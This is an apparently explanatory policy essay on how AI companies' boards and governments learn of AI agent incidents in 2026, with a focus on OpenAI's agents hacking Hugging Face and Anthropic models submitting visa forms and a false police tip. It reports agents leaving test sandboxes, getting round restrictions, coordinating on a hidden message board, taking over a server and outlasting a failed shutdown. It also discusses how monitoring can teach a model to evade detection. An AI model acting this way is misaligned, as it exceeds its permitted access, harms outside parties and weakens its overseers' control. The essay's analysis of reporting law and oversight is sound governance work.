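Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and OpenAI's commercial arm are all Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's records for purposes related to their role, but this right is of little use to directors who don't know there is anything to ask about. The law also expects directors to make a good-faith effort to ensure that news of the company's central risks reaches them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

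OpenAI's main body for this purpose is its Safety and Security Committee. When the company created it in May 2024, its leaders included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own company's safety decisions (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*). That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body that could delay launches (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). Altman was not among the members named then. Executives were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Conditions that Delaware's attorney general attached to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 also let the committee halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

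The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was a director of the Foundation but only an observer on the commercial company's board as of October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. An observer can hear what the company's directors hear and can object, but cannot vote. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026 and took a similar observer role. A day later he warned that a catastrophic loss of control could come "in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

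Most of these powers concern launches, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from the testing of an internal prototype. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes safety recommendations, executives can approve or reject them, and the committee oversees the executives' decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff to present material changes to the framework itself to the committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. It does not require staff to tell either body about an incident, so directors have no published guarantee of hearing when an agent breaks out of a test.

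By contrast, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust can therefore change who governs Anthropic, but this would be a slow way to respond to an agent that has already escaped. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer, who had to update the board regularly on substantial cases. That gave directors a clearer source of information than OpenAI's published documents do, although an agent can escape without anyone breaking the policy.

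Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went for approval to councils of company insiders, which rank well below Alphabet's board. Neither company's 2025 policy set a deadline for telling directors about an escaped agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge about board committees.

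### When the boards found out

No company appears to have published the date its board first learned of a 2026 incident. OpenAI has come closest. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI said it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on its new security controls. The committee must therefore have known something by that date, at most a day after investigators linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. On 24 July a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In its August technical report, OpenAI described regular reports to executives during the response but did not say when anyone first told a director.

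None of this shows whether the committee had heard about the May sighting, the June alert or the captured server before testing resumed on 7 July. It probably had not, since even the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board. If the committee heard nothing until 20 July, OpenAI's reporting lines failed and the directors had no chance to prevent the restart. But if the directors knew on 6 July and did not object, the fault lay in their judgement, and faster reporting would have changed nothing. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so they cannot say whether the committee needs better information or different members.

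The same problem arose again on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new security requirements but not who judged that the run met them, or whether the committee had a say. Executives can therefore take credit for board oversight when no one outside the company can check what the board did.

An older case shows that a company can tell its board about an incident without telling anyone outside the company. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff and directors that a hacker had broken in. They did not inform the FBI, because they saw no threat to national security, and they did not tell the public. Two people familiar with the matter revealed the details more than a year later, according to the Hungarian article *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (Portfolio,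 2024).

Board minutes and briefing papers could show what directors knew in 2026. METR and Redwood Research could not establish this because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Official investigators may be able to demand such records. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should look at management's decisions, and that an inquiry focused on the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". Their advice is sound here because evidence about the agents' behaviour cannot show when a director was briefed.

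### Formal power and the crisis of November 2023

Even a well-informed board may be unable to enforce its decisions. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was returning, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

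OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. They lost because the staff could leave and take much of the company's value with them, and because the directors never gave the staff a detailed reason for the dismissal. The directors also seem to have had too little information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

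An AI company's board may still be able to stop a dangerous run. Pausing a run threatens employees and investors much less than dismissing a popular chief executive, and directors with evidence of an escape would have a reason they could explain. OpenAI's pauses in August and September did not provoke a comparable revolt, but the company did not suggest when announcing them that the board had overruled anyone. Nobody knows what would happen if a board ordered a long and expensive halt against the wishes of its executives.

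A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the powers of the company's trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trustees act foolishly, but it also makes their power depend partly on investors who stand to lose money from a halt.

### OpenAI's new incident process

In its August technical report, OpenAI promised to centralise its response to incidents and add a protocol for misaligned models to its existing response plan. Behaviour such as attempts to get around limits or unauthorised coordination between runs would trigger escalation according to its severity. The protocol would also name the teams that must take part and specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Specifying who can approve a restart may be the most valuable part, because OpenAI has never said publicly who approved the restart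 on 7 July. The published outline gives the board no specific role in these decisions.

Much of this was still a plan in August, but the alert system was further along. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most severe alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at the same time, which should make it less likely that one team fails to pass a warning to another. Those teams have 30 minutes to dismiss an alert or pause the run. In terms of the earlier calculation, that is a very low threshold for stopping, which makes sense when a pause does little harm compared with the possible loss. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched.

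In September, OpenAI began letting anyone at the company flag a suspected incident for review by the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Reviewers sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, so the most serious incidents may well have no deadline.

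The process was soon tested. On 20 September, a research model in training contacted a public chatbot outside its permitted environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models afterwards. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made since July had proved insufficient.

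The warning travelled quickly, and the run stopped sooner after the alert than the hacking tests had in July. But it continued for about two hours past the 30-minute limit, even though a person had known about the alert almost from the start. This was a fairly easy case for escalation because a monitor caught a clear breach. The sighting in May was more ambiguous, and the team that made it had to decide whether to report it.

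Some former employees doubt that OpenAI's habits have changed. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at the company for more than three years, argues that it fixes safety problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In October, three dismissed safety researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's directors and the Safety and Security Committee, asking the company to protect open discussion of safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Employees who doubt that explanation may be less willing to use the new reporting route, even if it is true.

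## When must a company tell a government?

A company's leaders can choose whether to pass on a warning unless a law requires them to, and no general federal law in the United States does. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, concluded that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific rule.

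Two older kinds of law require companies to disclose some related incidents. Companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was still privately held in July. Every state also requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. An agent's escape from a test may trigger neither rule if it exposes no such data.

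Three US states and the EU have passed laws aimed specifically at AI developers. Only California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act applied during the incidents of 2026. The European Commission could not enforce the relevant part of the EU act until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's admission.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
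| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | The same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
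| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not confirmed | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| Are reports public? | No, but officials produce an anonymised annual summary | No duty to publish | No, but officials produce an anonymised annual summary | No |

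The New York penalties are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025. The Illinois details come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois Senate Democrats say the signed law kept both deadlines.

A company's report to California can be very short. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists its contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The penalty is also small. The act counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and even for a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

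Two other duties in SB 53 could reveal a problem even without a reportable incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They must also follow their own published safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't.

### What the state laws count as an incident

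The three state laws require a report when one of four things happens:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

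A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition virtually identical in all three states.

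SB 53 does not define "loss of control". A larger problem is that its loss-of-control clause applies only after someone has been hurt or killed. If an agent copied itself to servers around the world and nobody could shut it down, its developer would have nothing to report under this clause until someone was hurt or killed.

The 24-hour rule does not fix this. It applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so, read literally, it covers only events that already are critical safety incidents. A runaway agent about to hurt someone for the first time would qualify only if it had also met one of the other conditions in the definition.

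Only the deception clause can therefore trigger a report before anyone is harmed. Shortly after OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether the clause covered the Hugging Face break-in, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the attack might meet some parts of the clause, but that it was far from clear whether it met all of them.

The agents' behavior looks deceptive because they got around OpenAI's restrictions and went looking for stolen answers to a test. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI has since disclosed that the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. This probably weakens the case for deception, though an agent can be very dangerous without deceiving anyone.

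The exception for evaluations is less of an obstacle, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not an attack on a real company.

They thought the hardest requirement to satisfy was a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little. I think they slightly understate the case that the requirement was met, because the act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But the act provides no baseline for measuring an increase.

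The other incidents of 2026 fit the clause even less well. The Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police misled an outsider, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. As of 30 November, no breakout had clearly met the states' reporting threshold, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A cautious company could still report a doubtful case, but the law gives it little reason to.

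Arnold and Llerena's best criticism is that the definition is circular. Governments want incident reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the company must establish both before it has to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a safety failure. This would produce many more reports, which seems acceptable when each can be a few paragraphs long.

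California can also use other laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

### Applying the deadlines to Hugging Face

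Suppose a broader law had been in force that required companies to report agents breaching their limits, even if the agents harmed nobody. The deadline would then have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. The table shows the number of whole days from each of the four possible discovery dates.

| Date of discovery | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
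| 26 May (approximate) | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to its agents, a report due within 72 hours would have reached officials by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. A report due within 15 days would have had a deadline of 12 July, during the attack.

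If the deadlines ran from 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over a server, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack, and the 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after it ended. If they ran from 20 July, even a 24-hour deadline would have fallen on 21 July, which was too late to prevent anything and was the same day OpenAI told the public.

The date of discovery therefore matters more than the length of the deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, but moving the date of discovery from 20 July to 27 June brings it forward by 23 days.

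California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, while the period in the Illinois text starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Illinois wording is better because a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. But neither text specifies whose knowledge counts, which would have mattered at OpenAI, where on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the company's leaders did.

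An early report might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review reports and pass them to other authorities, but not halt a test. An official who read on 30 June that some agents had misused an internal service might well have filed the report and done nothing more. The report might have been more useful inside OpenAI, because whoever wrote it would have had to explain the event and might have learned of the May sighting while doing so.

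### The European investigation

The EU law has a different trigger. Article 55 requires companies to report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

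The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

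OpenAI probably gave the Commission its first notice within about a day of tracing the break-in to its agents, well inside the Code's five-day deadline. It had traced the break-in only the day before its public announcement, and a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

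The AI Office apparently objected to the content of the report. Fischer and Presta, citing an October Euronews article, write that the office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. At a summit in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The investigation consisted of requests for information about safety, external testing and monitoring.

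Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's requests for information are legally binding but come before formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments.

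The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The reported judgement that OpenAI's disclosure was insufficient is therefore not a formal finding that the company broke the law.

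It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

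OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing that serious cyberattacks fall outside the rules, because it signed a Code that sets a deadline for reporting them. Still, a voluntary code cannot widen the legal definition, and a court might read "serious harm to property" narrowly. The agents copied private code and obtained credentials, but they are not known to have destroyed anything of great value.

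The act also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This policy is sensible, since an escaped model can do damage whether or not anyone can buy it, but the courts have not tested it. The exemption may also be less useful to OpenAI than it looks. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reported that the unreleased model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

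The Commission may be able to bring a case without showing that the break-in was a "serious incident". Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI could still dispute how far the act covers research.

The uncertainty has already led to uneven reporting. OpenAI filed a formal report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, even though the incident apparently did no damage. It did not file one for another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

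### A duty based on broken safety claims

A proposal from before these incidents would require developers to report some events even if they caused no harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the argument, and the developer would have to report it to a federal agency within 24 hours.

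For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled user without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. If such a user succeeded with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if the user did no damage, because the claim would be in doubt. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also cover near-misses. His proposed agency would have more power than California's. It could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and require developers to improve their security.

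The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. A case for OpenAI's tests would probably have claimed that the agents could not reach the internet. The sighting on about 26 May would have contradicted that claim, and a report would have been due the next day.

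This is a much better trigger than the states' deception clause, because staff can compare an event with a written claim without deciding what the model intended. However, the developer writes the claims, so it could claim very little and have few incidents to report, or claim a great deal and perhaps have to report thousands of trivial ones. The agency would need to review the claims in advance and let developers group minor incidents.

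Congress has not created a federal duty to report. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules that include incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Under SB 53, California can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent.

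### Fast reports and good reports

One objection to a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline is that the report will be poor, because staff must write it while they are still trying to stop an agent and may not yet know what happened. The White House's later demand for immediate disclosure has the same problem. OpenAI's incomplete announcement of 21 July supports the objection, since a report to a government that day would probably have had similar gaps.

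But waiting for a complete account can be worse. After its agents breached an Australian government website, OpenAI waited about a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that if rapid reporting would interfere with the response, the company should send a simple notice at once and a thorough report after it has resolved the incident, or when officials ask for one. The EU already lets providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, submit an incomplete first report and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Code of Practice applies the same idea to general-purpose models through its updates and final report.

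A first notice could be as short as a paragraph that identifies the system involved and any known victims, and says whether the agent is still active. The company should also face little penalty if the notice turns out to be wrong. The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

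The states have neglected follow-up reports. Under both SB 53 and the Illinois text, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. A company could therefore send a few vague sentences on the third day and never add to them, unless officials found another way to compel it.

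## What can a government do once it knows?

A government that learns of an incident can question the company, warn possible victims, offer help or try to make the company stop. In 2026 US officials mostly asked questions. They were in contact with OpenAI after its admission in July, and by 23 July news reports said that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed on the break-in. Nothing published shows an official ordering OpenAI to halt anything. The company decided for itself when to shut down its models and when to resume training.

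The White House had also relied on requests in the spring, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to pause plans to give more operators of critical infrastructure access to the model. The administration then considered requiring government review before any powerful model's release. In May, The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reported that some officials wanted early access to new models without the power to block them. An executive order in June left pre-release testing voluntary.

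### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

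*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority. Congress has not given it power to inspect, fine or close a company, so it depends on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue companies, but chairing the force does not allow Clayton to order a company to stop a training run.

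### Twenty visa forms and a false police tip

The force faced its first case within a week. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July. It started with hacking tests in which the model should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests that gave the model access so it could attempt real-world tasks. The wider search found models using real websites in ways nobody had intended, though it found no incidents as serious as those Anthropic had reported over the summer.

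| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model acted | May (1 application) and August (19) | 18 July |
| Anthropic found out | Late September | 28 September |
| Anthropic told the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Public found out | By 9 October | By 9 October |

In its public report, Anthropic described a model submitting a real government form instead of a practice copy, but did not name the agency. The State Department separately confirmed the 20 incomplete visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August batch to 2025, which would mean Anthropic had missed it for more than a year. The 2025 date is probably a mistake, since MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing The New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026.

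Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the police tip during an automated test on randomly selected websites. The model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and left the name and contact fields empty. The site flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

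Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but intent is a poor measure of an incident's seriousness, because an invented witness could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person whatever the model intended.

According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), the model's instructions told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. The federal definition of a control incident covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, and a ban on destructive submissions surely implies a ban on lying to murder investigators. Criminal law fits the incident less well, because Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give the police false information, and neither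 the model nor the staff who ran the test clearly meets that description.

Some of the other cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, and obtained for free some public data that normally costs money. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified every agency involved and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

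### What the demand for immediate disclosure requires

Anthropic briefed the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. The same day, the force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. An FTC spokesman said that this was "not optional". But the announcement did not explain how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* pointed out.

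The demand also addressed the shorter of two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine more to tell the police. A rule requiring immediate disclosure could have removed most of the nine days. To shorten the 72 days, the government would have needed a rule about monitoring, because a company cannot disclose something it has not noticed.

On 15 October the force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. It assigned Michael to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts by users to defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including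 "model control and accountability", from the President's science advisers. The force has 120 days to produce recommendations, until about 12 February 2027 if the period began when it adopted the charter.

Two days later Clayton said the force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said that officials had responded to the visa applications by telling Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. These were sensible instructions, and Anthropic had good reason to follow them while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with less to lose might have ignored them.

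The Pentagon's Emil Michael has promised to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees inside the United States, so they could seriously disrupt an AI company. Using them this way would punish a company for withholding information, but it would not stop an AI agent that had already escaped the company's control.

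The task force met again on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A few days later, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had still not announced any mandatory requirements. In mid-November, companies therefore faced a firm demand for immediate disclosure but had no published procedure setting out what to report, to whom and by when.

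The task force also called for liability relief, but accounts differ on whom it would protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for organisations whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. Geller's version is probably more accurate, because it quotes the task force on organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, which describes victims. If so, the policy might have helped Hugging Face but would not have helped OpenAI.

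The administration seems to favour lawsuits against developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants them instead of new rules, and that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. Clayton, however, said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Justice Department formed an AI task force in November and issued guidance to prosecutors in December on judging companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but it may also make them reluctant to write down what went wrong.

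### What responders should do under the federal practices

The government's most detailed advice came from NIST, the NSA and CISA, the agencies that defined the term "control incident" on 16 October. Their ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are voluntary, but the agencies remind companies to meet any reporting duties they already have by law.

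Responders should first stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. The evidence includes the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environments it ran in, its network logs and any actions that the safeguards blocked. Blocked actions can show what an agent was trying to do before it found something that worked, but they are easy to overlook. Logs should be tamper-resistant and complete enough to reconstruct what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

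Investigators should then establish the root cause and check whether similar agents took part or had escaped the same controls. Responders should cancel any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild compromised systems and close hidden communication channels. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. According to National Law Review, they should also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agents did. Senior leaders should record the remaining risk and approve the restart only if they are satisfied with it.

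OpenAI's repairs in early July would have met some of these recommendations, but the company resumed testing without understanding why its agents had taken over a server. A search for other agents involved could have led responders to the message board, and a root-cause investigation might have uncovered the sighting in May.

One recommendation specific to AI is that if an incident happens during training, the company should recover without rewarding the behaviour that caused it or making such behaviour harder to detect. If a company retrains a model each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to obey the rule or to avoid being caught, and the two results can look the same from the outside.

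Under the practices, the company's leaders alone decide whether to restart. The practices advise companies to use independent auditors, but they give the government no veto and don't require companies to wait for its reply. They may still gain some legal force over time, because a court deciding whether a company acted reasonably could use them as a benchmark, as National Law Review suggests. A company that restarted without checking its shutdown mechanism would then find it hard to claim that nobody could have known better.

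NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents. One part may cover attacks that involve AI systems, and another may cover misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. That would be a serious problem for any plan that requires an official to approve the first step.

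### Emergency plans for a worse case

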